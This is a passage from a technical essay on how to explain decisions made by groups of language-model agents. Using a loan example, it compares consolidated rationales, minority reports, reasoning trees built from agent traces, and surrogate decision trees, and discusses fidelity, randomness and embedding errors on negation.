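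Cui and colleagues present the score as a way to improve accuracy, cost and resistance to attacks, and do not discuss how to explain its outputs. Their prompt against conformity still produces material for an explanation, because each agent has to identify specific errors in the others' reasoning, state whether it will revise its conclusion, and justify the choice. But these statements can be unreliable. In one sample trace, on whether Albany in Georgia will reach 100,000 inhabitants before Albany in New York, an agent writes that it will revise its conclusion because of the others' reasoning, then says it will keep the same answer. A tree built from the first statement would include a change of mind that did not happen. The score avoids this mistake because it compares only the answers.

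### A single rationale

There are at least three views on what to tell the person affected by a decision that the agents disagreed about. One is that a final agent should combine their work into a single rationale. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) describes an architecture in which several different models answer the same prompt without seeing each other's outputs. A reasoning agent then compares the outputs, looks for conflicts and unsupported claims, and writes one result. Only this agent has the authority to decide, so in the terms used here it is a judge that also writes the explanation.

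The best argument for this is that people need a usable answer from someone who is accountable for it. A loan applicant, for example, deals with the bank and not with its individual agents. List and Pettit similarly argue that promotion committees, trusts and public bodies have to justify their decisions as a group, using principles they can apply again. Giving one agent authority is also one of their ways to avoid the dilemma. And because the reasoning agent makes the decision, its rationale is at least the decider's own account and not another agent's summary.

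Consolidation can remove the disagreement that explains the result. Bandara and colleagues have the reasoning agent discard outliers along with unsafe and unverifiable content. In the loan case, C is the outlier on income, B on the documents, and A on the outcome. Dropping these three opinions leaves a refusal with two reasons to approve. A fluent model would probably avoid this contradiction by writing something more sensible, such as that the loan was refused because of the documents. That rationale would be coherent, but it would present B's opinion as the group's, even though the majority had found the documents sound.

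Bandara and colleagues keep all the original outputs, so an auditor could discover this, but the applicant could not, because they see only the final text. Bandara and colleagues tested the architecture on tasks such as writing news podcasts and interpreting dental images, with more emphasis on transparency than on accuracy. In the podcast case, they report fewer invented statements than with single models. That is a benefit, but a text free of invented facts can still give the wrong reason for a decision.

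### Separate reasons

Another option is to report the decision rule and each agent's reasons separately. For the loan, this takes only a few lines. The system refuses when at least two of the three agents vote to refuse. B refused because of the documents, C refused because of the income, and A found no problem. This explanation avoids the discursive dilemma because it assigns no opinion to the group. Readers can recompute the vote and challenge each reason on its own. Mirsky and colleagues favor a similar approach. They argue that explanations should keep their links to the evidence and let users correct the premises, and they warn that a single recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed.

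The main objection is that a list of opinions is not a justification. The applicant learns that B and C disagreed about both questions, and she may reasonably ask which of them the bank believes. With seven agents and four rounds, the list also becomes too long for most people to read. Listing the reasons separately also doesn't make them true, since B may have misreported why it voted no.

### Decision packets and minority reports

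A decision packet tries to keep the dissent and still give the reader something to act on. Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, has four agents deliberate in different roles: one defines the problem, one looks for new options, one challenges them and one combines the results. Every session ends with a packet that contains:

- the selected option and its rationale
- the objections that remain unresolved
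- a minority report, with the dissenting agents' reasoning and confidence
- the next steps
- the conditions for reopening the decision

For the loan, the minority report would set out A's case for approval, and the packet might allow the bank to reopen the decision if the applicant supplies a signed copy of her documents or a newer payslip. This gives her more to act on than either of the other approaches. The packet also states when the procedure had to force a result. If the agents have not converged by the last round, the system compares the remaining options in pairs and, if necessary, applies a series of tie-breakers. In the last one, the combining agent chooses between the top two options. This fallback decided 51% of sessions, so it would have been wrong to describe those decisions as agreements.

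Prakash tested the method on 45 tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for all agents and a newer Gemini model to score the results from 1 to 10. In a hidden-profile task, no single perspective includes all the information.

| Measure | Single agent | Unstructured debate | Deliberation with packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 8.84 | 7.75 | 8.24 |
| Quality, hidden-profile tasks | 9.25 | 9.03 | 9.56 |
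| Quality, routine tasks | 7.88 | 8.58 | 5.39 |
| Outputs with a minority report | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Risks named per task | 10.5 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Objections named per task | 7.3 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Tokens per task | 3,809 | 9,458 | 237,565 |

The packets took about 62 times as many tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) as a single agent. The single agent's answers scored higher overall and named about twice as many risks and objections. If the aim is only to warn the reader about weaknesses in a decision, asking one model to list them seems to work better and use far fewer tokens. The packets' advantage must be that they record which agents objected and what happened to their objections.

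That record is less informative than it looks at 98%. Only the deliberation system had instructions to write minority reports, so the zeros for the other systems mean little. And since at most one of the 45 sessions lacked a report, at least four of the five routine tasks produced one. Prakash observed that the agents invented tensions on these simple problems. When nearly every decision comes with a dissent, the reader can't tell from a dissent that a case was contested. The agent whose role is to challenge may have objected because its prompt told it to. Prakash also warns that challengers may soften their objections over several rounds, so that a real doubt never reaches the report.

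Another weakness is that Prakash checked whether packets contained the conditions for reopening, but not whether these predictions about what would change the decision were correct. Prakash also acknowledges that readers may ignore the minority report, and the evaluation included no human readers.

Separate reporting is the most useful of these approaches to start with. Readers can check a consolidated rationale only against the agents' own answers and the rule, and a packet is largely a separate report with dissent and reopening conditions added. For three agents and one vote, the full report is short enough to give directly to the applicant. For longer debates, a summary makes sense if it attributes each reason to the agents who gave it and the full record remains available.

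### When the agents disagree about values

How much of the disagreement to report also depends on its subject. More information may settle a disagreement about a fact, but it probably won't settle one between agents that accept the same facts and give different weight to safety and free expression. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) argues that systems should treat the second kind as information about the case, not as an error to remove.

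One method sorts cases by the average similarity of the agents' traces, calculated from embeddings, and by the share of agents that support the most popular decision. A threshold on each measure divides the cases into four groups, each with a default action. Other rules can override that action when the risk is high or the law requires a human decision.

To test the scheme, Wawer and Chudziak gave five agents 600 social media items from a hate speech dataset to keep or remove. The agents used the same model, but their prompts emphasised different concerns: harm, context, community norms, free expression and law. Wawer and Chudziak then compared the four groups with how much the original human labellers had disagreed about the items, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

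| Traces | Votes | Default action | Items | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | Decide, but keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Similar | Agree | Decide automatically | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Split | Seek more context | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Split | Pass to a human | 76 | 0.782 |

People also tended to disagree on cases where the agents' votes split. This is good evidence that a split vote can reflect something about the case, and a reason to report it. Wawer and Chudziak interpret split votes with similar traces as a conflict of values, and split votes with different traces as uncertainty about what the case is. This distinction matters most to the argument, but the data support it much less. Human disagreement differs by only 0.03 between the two groups, and it would probably be high in both whatever its source. Embedding similarity is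 also a crude guide to shared reasons, as Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge and as Wang and Yang's results suggest.

The row for similar traces and agreeing votes raises doubts about the default actions. The scheme treats these cases as easy and decides them automatically, but people disagreed about them far more than about cases where the agents agreed for different reasons. The row covers only 24 items, so the figure may be unstable, but it fits the idea that agreement for different reasons is stronger evidence than five copies of one model repeating the same argument.

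The scheme was only slightly better at finding contested items than using the traces alone, without the votes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that were contested with the share of contested items that were flagged, was 0.548, compared with 0.503 for traces alone and 0.401 for random guessing. About 60% of the items it flagged were not highly contested.

Even so, the distinction between facts and values is useful when writing an explanation. B's doubt about the documents may be purely factual. If a page lacks a signature, for instance, the applicant can fix it. C's doubt about the income may instead be about values, since A and C could agree on every figure in her payslips and still disagree about how large a margin the bank should require from someone with irregular earnings. Another payslip would not settle that disagreement, so it would be more useful to explain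 which margin is disputed and who at the bank has the authority to set it.

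## Trees built from the agents' messages

A reasoning tree can explain the loan decision without a group opinion about the documents, just as a list of separate reasons can. Its branches would end in two refusals and one approval, and any steps the agents share would be on a common path.

The main difficulty in building a tree from the agents' messages is deciding when two differently worded steps are the same. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a numerical measure of similarity to decide. Its system, AgentAuditor, builds a reasoning tree from the agents' traces, then has a language model choose a path through it instead of taking a majority vote. The tree-building step can also be used alone to lay out what the agents wrote, whatever the decision rule.

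### How AgentAuditor builds the tree

A program first cuts each trace into short steps, each containing one operation or one statement of fact, and computes an embedding for every step. It then inserts the traces one after another:

```
for each agent i:
    u = root
    for each step s in the trace of agent i:
        v = the child of u with the highest cos(h(s), m_v)
        if v exists and cos(h(s), m_v) >= t:
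            m_v = (1 - w) m_v + w h(s)           (merge)
        else:
            v = a new child of u, with m_v = h(s)  (branch)
        add i to the list of agents at v
        u = v
```

Here h(s) is the embedding of the step, m_v is a running average of the embeddings at node v, and t is the threshold for a merge. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how far a new step moves the average. The list of agents at each node shows which agents wrote the steps there.

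The program compares a new step only with the children of the node that the agent's path has reached. Two agents that make the same points in a different order therefore end up on separate branches, and once two paths split, they never rejoin, even if every later step is identical.

The tree can also depend on the order in which the program inserts the agents. Suppose t is 0.7, w is 0.5, and the embeddings of three agents' first steps point at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The cosine of 40 degrees is 0.77, so the middle step can merge with either neighbour. If the program inserts the 0-degree step first and the 40-degree step second, they merge, and their average points at 20 degrees. The 80-degree step is then 60 degrees away, with a cosine of 0.5, so it opens its own branch. In the reverse order, the 40-degree step merges with the 80-degree step instead. It would be sensible to build the tree in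 several orders and distrust any node whose list of agents changes.

### The loan tree

Suppose that each of the three loan agents writes one step about the income, one about the documents and then its vote. The threshold is 0.80, the similarities are invented, and the program inserts A first, so A's steps simply form a path. These are the comparisons that follow:

| New step | Existing step | Similarity | Result |
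|---|---|---|---|
| B: "Her income is enough for this loan" | "The income suffices" | 0.91 | merge |
| B: "A signature is missing" | "The documents are sound" | 0.55 | branch |
| C: "Her earnings are too irregular" | "The income suffices" | 0.62 | branch |

The remaining steps have nothing to merge with and become new nodes:

```
Application
|-- The income suffices [A, B]
|   |-- The documents are sound [A]
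|   |   |-- approve [A]
|   |-- A signature is missing [B]
|       |-- refuse [B]
|-- Her earnings are too irregular [C]
    |-- The documents are sound [C]
        |-- refuse [C]
```

This tree keeps C's favourable view of the documents, which C's path through the bank's own policy tree leaves out. However, A and C's agreement about the documents is not obvious, because the same statement appears on two distant branches. To count the agents that accepted the documents, a reader has to search the whole tree.

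### When opposite statements merge

Now suppose that C had written "The income does not suffice". An embedding mostly reflects what a sentence is about, and this sentence shares its topic and nearly all its words with "The income suffices". With a similarity of 0.94, the program merges them. C's next step then merges with A's remark about the documents. If the program compares the votes word for word, so that "approve" and "refuse" stay apart, the result is:

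```
Application
|-- The income suffices [A, B, C]
    |-- The documents are sound [A, C]
    |   |-- approve [A]
    |   |-- refuse [C]
    |-- A signature is missing [B]
        |-- refuse [B]
```

The tree leaves out C's only objection. It lists C among the agents who were satisfied with the income, so C seems to refuse an applicant who meets both of the bank's conditions.

The value of 0.94 is realistic. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives an example in which the encoder gte-base-en-v1.5 scores the similarity of a sentence and its negation at 0.94, but that of the same sentence and a paraphrase at only 0.82, although human raters considered the paraphrase almost identical in meaning. No threshold handles both pairs correctly. A threshold of 0.82 or below merges both the paraphrase and the negation with the original sentence, and one above 0.94 separates both from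 it. A threshold between the two scores gives the worst result, because the program then treats the paraphrase as disagreement and the negation as agreement.

Most of the encoders in that comparison failed on the same pair of sentences, though one pair is little evidence of how often this happens. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports the same problem when grading answers with the encoder GTE-large-en-v1.5. Among the sentences compared, a reference answer and its negation were the second most similar pair, after the reference answer and the tested model's conclusion. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) treats negation as a persistent weakness of text encoders and tries to reduce it with further training on contrasting sentences written by a language model.

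Yang, Li and colleagues tried an encoder based on a language model, which slightly raised AgentAuditor's accuracy. They do not report how often the program merged opposite statements. Accuracy is a poor measure of this because the system can choose the right answer even when its tree misrepresents one of the agents.

For an explanation, a wrong merge is usually worse than a wrong branch. A needless branch shows a disagreement that didn't exist, but a reader can compare the two steps and see that they mean the same. A reader can't spot a wrong merge unless the node keeps every agent's original sentence, which is easy to do. The program can also run a contradiction classifier, like the one Wang and Yang used to compare reasons, before allowing any merge. If the relevant questions are known in advance, as they are for the loan, the agents can also answer them in fixed yes-or-no fields, which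 the program can compare without embeddings.

### Choosing between branches

AgentAuditor looks for disagreement at every node with two or more children. Yang, Li and colleagues call such a node a critical divergence point. For each one, a program assembles a packet containing the shared steps up to the fork, the next few steps on each branch, the agents on each branch, and a label for the type of fork, which depends on its depth. A fork near the root suggests that the agents approached the problem differently, while a fork after a long shared path suggests that one of them made a mistake in carrying out a common plan.

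A language model, the auditor, reads the packet and picks a branch. It checks whether the facts and arithmetic are right, whether the steps follow from the shared history, and whether they respect the problem's constraints. It returns its choice, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and a written justification. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system discards the other branches and moves on to the next fork. If not, it keeps several paths open and has the auditor compare the complete traces at the end, because one early mistake could otherwise eliminate the correct answer.

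In a worked example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. Cheese pizzas have 12 slices and pepperoni pizzas have 8, so they need 36/12 + 24/8 = 6 pizzas. One agent adds the two kinds of slices together before converting them into pizzas, which cannot work when the pizzas have different numbers of slices. Another counts a seventh eater, Kate. The auditor rejects each error at the fork where it first appears. This is a good explanation of why the agents' answers differ, and it is much shorter than three full solutions.

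In the loan example, the auditor can reach a different decision from the majority vote. At the root, it has to choose between sufficient income and irregular earnings. If it sides with A and B, it must next choose between sound documents and a missing signature. If it then sides with A, the system approves the loan, although two of the three agents voted against it. That might be the better decision. A bank that decides by vote can use the tree to show what its agents wrote, but it can't use the auditor's path to explain its decision, because the auditor took no part in the vote.

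A wrong merge also affects the auditor's choice. When C's objection to the income is lost in the shared history, the tree has no fork about income for the auditor to examine. C's refusal then appears to contradict the steps before it, so the auditor has a good reason to reject it.

### Training the auditor to resist the majority

A group of agents with the same underlying model tends to repeat the same mistakes. If each of N agents is right with probability p, and c is the average correlation between the correctness of two agents, the share of right agents has this variance:

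```
p (1 - p) / N  x  (1 + (N - 1) c)
```

With c = 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, which is why a large majority is normally reliable when p is above one half. With p = 0.7 and c = 0.3, the variance is 0.112 for three agents and still 0.064 for a hundred, close to its limit of 0.063, so adding more agents barely helps. A tree can merge arguments that agents repeat into one branch, so that the auditor compares the arguments instead of counting how many agents made each one.

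The auditor may still favour the branch with more names on it. To counter this, Yang, Li and colleagues collect past cases in which the majority was wrong and at least one agent was right. For each case they find the first fork between the path to the correct answer and the path to the majority's answer. The training example consists of the packet x at that fork, a preferred response r that chooses the correct branch, and a rejected response q that chooses the majority's branch. The packet includes the number of supporters, so the misleading cue is in plain view. The auditor then learns by direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training a model on pairs of better and worse responses:

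```
loss = - average of log S( b [ log( P(r|x) / P0(r|x) )
                             - log( P(q|x) / P0(q|x) ) ] )
```

P is the probability that the auditor assigns to a response, P0 is the probability that a frozen copy of the auditor from before the training assigns to it, b is a scaling constant, and S is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the auditor's probability of r relative to q increases compared with the frozen copy's.

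Training on examples where the correct branch nearly always has fewer supporters could teach the auditor to simply side with minorities. The test results suggest that this did not happen to a large extent. Where the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the right answer on 97.3% of the GSM8K questions (arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren) and 91.7% of the AMC questions (competition mathematics).

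### What the accuracy results support

Yang, Li and colleagues tested AgentAuditor with five existing ways of organising a group of agents, normally with three agents and three rounds. The models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters). The columns below differ only in the last stage and show average accuracy over GSM8K, AMC, MATH (also competition problems) and MMLU.

| Group set-up | Majority vote | Judge model | AgentAuditor |
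|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Debate | 56.3% | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| Group-Debate | 57.7% | 59.1% | 60.9% |
| DyLan | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| GPTSwarm | 56.7% | 57.6% | 59.8% |
| AgentPrune | 56.1% | 57.3% | 58.8% |

The reported gains were up to 5 points over a majority vote and up to 3 over a judge, though the largest differences on single benchmarks were 5.7 and 3.8 points. The gain over voting was 3.0 to 5.7 points on GSM8K and AMC but only 0.7 to 2.1 on MMLU, where fewer steps are arithmetic that a model can check. A loan decision is probably more like MMLU in this respect. Gains also shrank with better models. On GSM8K, they were 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B.

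It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the tree. In four of the set-ups, Yang, Li and colleagues also trained the auditor on ordinary preference pairs instead of specially chosen majority failures. Averaged over GSM8K and AMC, this version beat the judge by 0.8 points, compared with 2.5 for the version trained on majority failures. Most of the lead over a judge may therefore come from the choice of training examples. Testing a judge that reads the full traces after the same training would settle the question, but they do not report such a test.

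When the majority was wrong but some agent was right, AgentAuditor found the right answer in 65.4% of cases on GSM8K and 81.8% on AMC. A majority vote scores zero on these cases by definition. The judge's score on GSM8K is 6.7% in the table, almost 59 points lower than AgentAuditor's, but the gap reported in the text is roughly 9 points on both benchmarks. The table may be missing a digit. The AMC figures may also rest on very few questions, since every score in the column for correct majorities is an exact multiple of one twelfth.

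AgentAuditor used fewer tokens than the judge, 973 per question against 1,762, because the auditor reads short packets instead of complete traces. All of these results are about the accuracy of the final answer and the number of tokens used to reach it. Apart from worked examples, the study does not test whether the tree represents the traces correctly or helps a reader understand the decision.

### Agents that write the tree themselves

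Another way to avoid merging errors is to have the agents write their reasoning as a tree from the start. *MAT-Cell* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents that must identify a cell's type from its active genes.

A language model first lists the genes expected in each plausible cell type. One agent uses this list to propose a few candidates, and another gives each of five verifiers a different role, such as checking for genes that would rule a candidate out. Each verifier then writes a small tree with two premises and a claim. For instance, the genes CD8A, CD8B and GZMA indicate a CD8+ T cell; the sample shows these genes; so the sample is a CD8+ T cell. These trees go into a shared tree, which the verifiers read before challenging each other's branches and writing new ones. The debate ends when all five labels match after a program standardizes spelling and known synonyms.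 If they still differ after three rounds, a decision agent reads the shared tree and chooses a label.

The fixed format helps explain decisions because it separates the general rule from the facts of the case. If C wrote in this format, one premise might be that the bank requires steady earnings and the other that the applicant's payslips vary from month to month. A could accept the premise about the payslips and reject the rule. In AgentAuditor's tree, "her earnings are too irregular" combines the two premises, so the reader can't tell which one A disputes.

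The accuracy results provide little evidence about the value of this format. When the system had to come up with the possible labels itself, MAT-Cell with the open model Qwen3-30B averaged 75.5%, compared with 64.2% for the best single model that reasoned step by step. But a stronger model, Gemini 3, wrote the list of expected genes. When Qwen3-30B wrote its own list, MAT-Cell scored 59.3%, barely above the 58.8% that Qwen3-30B scored alone with step-by-step reasoning. When the system received the possible labels in advance, MAT-Cell scored 63.3% with Gemini's list and 50.3% with Qwen3-30B's, while Qwen3-30B alone scored 48.6%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better biological information, and the debate over trees adds one or two points at most.

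In 200 batches of human cells, the average rate of full agreement rose from 76.3% after the first round of debate to 90.5% after the last. Average accuracy was 73.3% for the batches that reached consensus and 67.7% for the 23 that the decision agent had to settle, so even a unanimous claim in the shared tree was often wrong. Yang, Zang and colleagues prove that unanimous verifiers rarely accept a false claim, but the proof assumes that the verifiers err independently, which is hard to defend when all five run on the same model and read the same tree. Allowing more rounds of debate did not reliably improve accuracy either. On liver cells, accuracy rose from 70.4% with a limit of two rounds to 79.1% with three, then fell to 66.7% with four.

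A shared tree also changes what the agents write. A verifier in the second round may repeat a premise because it read it in the tree. But the tree keeps the earlier rounds, so a reader can check which agent wrote the premise first. Yang, Zang and colleagues describe the tree as an auditable debate trace, not a formal proof. They use it to follow individual decisions but do not score how well it explains them.

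### Asking a model to write the tree

The simplest method is to give a language model the finished transcript and ask it for a tree. This needs no threshold, and a capable model will normally recognise that "does not suffice" is the opposite of "suffices". It can also see that A and C agree about the documents even though they reached them by different paths. For the loan, it might produce this:

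```
Does the income suffice?
|-- no  --> refuse [C]
|-- yes --> Are the documents sound?
            |-- no  --> refuse [B]
            |-- yes --> approve [A]
```

This tree is the bank's policy with the agents' names attached. It puts every vote in the right place and is easier to read than AgentAuditor's version. But the three traces contain nine steps, counting the votes, and the tree leaves out one, C's statement that the documents are sound.

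A model can also add things to the tree. Under the missing signature, it might insert the question "Can the applicant supply a signed copy?", with a branch to "approve". This is sensible advice, but no agent gave it. An invented connection, such as a path that joins B's objection to C's, is harder to spot than an invented step.

AgentAuditor and MAT-Cell do not test trees of this kind, so their accuracy figures do not show whether such a tree is accurate. Two simple measures would be the omission rate, which is the share of steps in the transcript that are missing from the tree, and the invention rate, which is the share of nodes and connections in the tree that no message supports. The loan tree above has an omission rate of one in nine, or 11%. To measure either rate, someone must first mark the steps in the transcript, preferably before seeing the tree.

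A program can do some of the checking. The prompt can require every node to cite a message and quote a complete sentence from it, and the program can confirm that the message contains that sentence. The quotation needs to be a complete sentence because a search for "the documents are sound" would also find a match in "I doubt that the documents are sound". This check catches invented quotations but not omissions or false connections. To find omissions, a second model could try to recover each agent's answers from the tree alone. It would fail to recover C's view of the documents, and the system could then add the missing step.

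### A record of what the agents wrote

With these checks, a reasoning tree can support a statement such as "B wrote that a signature was missing, and then voted to refuse". It can't show that B refused because of the signature, since B's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. It also can't restore facts that dropped out of the discussion before the messages used to build the tree.

AgentAuditor's tree supports slightly stronger claims about how the system reached its output, because the system uses the tree to decide. The record of which branch the auditor discarded at each fork therefore shows part of that process. But the auditor's written justification for discarding a branch is another message from a language model, and needs the same caution as B's remark about the signature.

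## Trees fitted to the system's past decisions

A surrogate tree doesn't rely on what the agents write about themselves. A program fits it to past cases and the system's outputs, and never needs to read a trace. For the bank, this takes four steps:

1. Collect past applications and the system's output for each one.
2. Describe each application by features that a person can read, such as the ratio of income to repayment.
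3. Fit a tree that predicts the output from the features. The program picks the question that best separates refusals from approvals, then does the same within each branch until it reaches a size limit.
4. For a new applicant, read off the path through the tree. The answers along it are the explanation.

If y(x) is the system's output for case x, the fidelity of a tree T is:

```
fidelity = (number of cases with T(x) = y(x)) / (number of cases)
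```

The cases should be ones that the program did not use for fitting, because a large enough tree can simply memorise its examples. Suppose the bank tests its tree on 200 such files, of which the system refused 160 and approved 40:

```
Is the income at least three times the repayment?
|-- no  --> refuse    (matches the system on 106 of 110 files)
|-- yes --> Is every page signed?
            |-- no  --> refuse    (46 of 50)
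            |-- yes --> approve   (32 of 40)
```

The tree matches 184 outputs, so its fidelity is 92%. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) also defines fidelity at the end of a single path, which is more relevant to a particular applicant. In this tree, that fidelity is 92% for an applicant with an unsigned page but only 80% for one the tree approves.

Their tool can also search a tree for the smallest change that would lead to a different outcome, within limits that the user sets. For an applicant with enough income and one unsigned page, that change is signing the page. The search uses only the tree, so its result applies to the system only if the tree imitates the system well, as State and colleagues acknowledge.

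Extra questions can raise fidelity but make the tree harder to read. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, fitted a tree to a neural network that controls a power grid. The tree has 100 endings and paths of up to 18 questions, but it chose the network's preferred action in only 78.3% of test cases. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites an argument that people may find a deep tree harder to follow than a small neural network.

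### Imitating an agent that acts repeatedly

In the loan system, one decision doesn't affect which file comes next. But when an agent moves through a building, each step determines what it sees next. A tree that imitates the agent may make one wrong turn and reach a room that the agent never visited and that the tree therefore has no examples from.

DAgger, an established algorithm for imitation, deals with this by collecting examples from the places where the tree itself ends up:

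```
D = situations the agent met, each with the action it took
repeat:
    fit a tree T to D
    let T act, and record the situations it reaches
    ask the agent what it would do in each of them
    add these situations and answers to D
```

The loop requires an agent that can answer new questions, so a log of past decisions is not enough. A surrogate for a whole debate has the same problem as one for a moving agent, because each agent's answer becomes part of the others' next input.

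*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses DAgger to fit a tree to an agent, takes the path for the current situation, and has a language model turn the path into prose. The model's prompt contains a description of the environment, three worked examples, the checks on the path, and the agent's action. In one worked example, the path has 32 checks, such as whether a certain room contains rubble. A human expert wrote the explanation for this example, which says that the engineer is moving east to clear the rubble in one room but leaves out another room on the path that also has rubble. Turning a path into prose therefore involves a second selection of what matters, after the one made in fitting the tree.

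The agents that Zhang and colleagues explained were hand-written programs rather than language models, so the explanations could be checked against the programs' known rules. The agents were a medic and an engineer searching 20 rooms for victims, a Pacman player, and an agent looking for a red ball among other objects. The trees chose the same action as the agent 83% to 100% of the time in search and rescue, 77.9% in Pacman and 75.0% in the ball task. The method gives no explanation when the tree and the agent disagree, which is sensible but leaves a quarter of the actions in the ball task unexplained. The quality scores cover only cases where the tree matched the agent.

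The next table shows how often a human expert judged that GPT-4's explanations identified the agent's strategy in search and rescue. The expert usually checked 20 explanations per figure. GPT-4 received the tree's path, a sample of the agent's past actions, or no information about the agent's behaviour. In the ambiguous situations, an agent that rescues first and one that searches first would make the same move.

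| Agent's strategy | Situation | Path | Past actions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue first | distant goal | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue first | ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search first | distant goal | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Search first | ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | any | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume the agent was trying to rescue people, which was reasonable but often wrong. A language model explaining a loan refusal without evidence about the system could make the same mistake and give the reason a sensible bank would have had.

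The path helped less with details. When the agent searched first and was about to reach its goal, explanations based on the path named the right goal 70% of the time, compared with 95% for those based on past actions and 90% for those based on neither. A path covers only the checks behind the current action, so it also gives little information about what the agent will do next. When a rescuing agent was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly 40% of the time with the path and 65% without any information about behaviour.

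### What readers gained from the explanations

In a user study, 29 people, mostly students, watched an agent in the search-and-rescue task, guessed its next move, read an explanation, and guessed again. They predicted significantly better with the prose made from the path than with no explanation, prose made from past actions, or a plain list of the checks on the path. Zhang and colleagues report odds ratios of 14.2, 18.1 and 4.0 for these comparisons, but their main text and appendix assign the three numbers differently, so the size of each effect is unclear. They found no significant difference between the prose made from the path and explanations by a human expert, but this comparison rests on only 16 pairs of answers in which only one of the two explanations led to a correct guess, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

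Participants liked the prose made from past actions about as much as the prose made from the path, even though it helped them less with prediction, and they liked the expert's explanations more. Some said in interviews that they preferred an explanation even though it did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also did not reliably spot invented facts.

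*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported different preferences. Its 40 participants, who gave 1,106 answers in total, preferred the path-based prose to both alternatives and did not prefer the expert's. Predicting the agent's next move is a better test than either set of ratings because it has a correct answer, but readers might predict the move correctly and still misunderstand the agent's reasons.

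The 2023 version also let ten people question the language model about its explanation. They found this useful mainly when the agent unexpectedly searched first. Many of their questions were "what if" questions, which the language model answered itself. For a loan decision, it would be safer to change the applicant's file and run the system again, or at least to follow the changed file through the tree.

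### A high score from a trivial rule

A fidelity of 92% sounds high, but a rule that refuses everyone would match 160 of the 200 outputs, or 80%. The rule is wrong on 40 files and the tree on 16, so the tree makes 60% fewer errors:

```
gain over the trivial rule = (0.92 - 0.80) / (1 - 0.80) = 0.60
```

Scoring refusals and approvals separately also helps. The tree matches 152 of the 160 refusals (95%) and 32 of the 40 approvals (80%). The average of these two shares, called balanced accuracy, is 87.5% for the tree and 50% for the rule that always refuses.

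Studies of language models that stand in for people in surveys often neglect this comparison. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers on such models and found that 35 checked only whether the average prediction for each question matched the average human answer. Shuffling a question's predictions among the people would not change their average, so a match is no evidence that the model uses any information about individual people.

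Totals can also hide errors in individual cases. The loan tree approves 40 files, as many as the system does, but the system refused eight of those 40. Similar accuracy on individual cases can likewise hide differences in the totals. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) compared five stand-ins for a language model that decides whether simulated people change their opinions. They scored about equally well on individual cases, but a version with slightly lower accuracy could come much closer to the overall rate of change.

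### When the system does not repeat itself

The agents' answers are partly random, so the same application can lead to different outputs. Suppose the bank runs all 200 files a second time and gets the same answer for 190 of them, or 95%. A tree always gives the same answer for the same features, so it can't match outputs that change by chance.

The highest fidelity that a tree could reach depends on how the randomness is spread over the files. If p is the probability of the system's more common answer to a file, then:

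```
two runs of the system agree with probability     p^2 + (1 - p)^2
the best possible tree agrees with probability    p
```

If p is the same for every file, a repeat rate of 95% means that p is about 0.974. If the system instead decides one file in ten at random, with even odds, and always decides the rest the same way, the best tree agrees with it 95% of the time. The limit on agreement is therefore between 95% and 97.4%, so even the best possible tree would miss 5 to 10 of the 200 files on average. The bank's tree missed 16, which looks rather better against this limit than against a perfect score.

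If the system's decision on an applicant's file is effectively random, the most useful thing the bank could tell her is that a second run might approve the loan. The tree will instead show a definite reason for the rejection, such as an unsigned page.

Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, measured the repeat rate of real language model agents. They used a small neural network, not a tree, to imitate 200 agents in a stock market simulator. Each agent reads news, writes an analysis and decides whether to buy or sell, and the network predicts each agent's trades rather than a joint decision. To measure the repeat rate, they reran 1,998 recorded decisions about 20 times each. In one condition they kept the agent's recorded analysis, and in the other the agent wrote a new one before each decision. The first two rows give balanced accuracy against the recorded decisions.

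| | Analysis kept | New analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents repeating themselves | 93.7% | 78.6% |
| Stand-in | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Stand-in relative to the agents | 97.1% | 92.3% |
| Constant answer relative to the agents | 53.4% | 63.6% |

Niu and colleagues stress that the relative score is not an accuracy. A constant answer scores more than 50%, and the score can exceed 100% because a stand-in that always gives the agent's more common answer matches the agent more often than a random rerun does. If a constant answer counts as zero and the agents' own repeat rate as 100%, the stand-in scores 93.8% with the analysis kept and 78.8% with a new one. The study covers one simulator and one recorded run, so other systems may be more or less repeatable.

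Much of the randomness came from the text an agent wrote before it decided. To find a debate's repeat rate, the bank should therefore rerun the whole discussion, not just the final vote.

### Equal fidelity, different explanations

Another program, with other features to choose from, might fit this tree to the bank's decisions:

```
Has the applicant held her job for at least two years?
|-- no  --> refuse
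|-- yes --> Does she have another loan?
            |-- yes --> refuse
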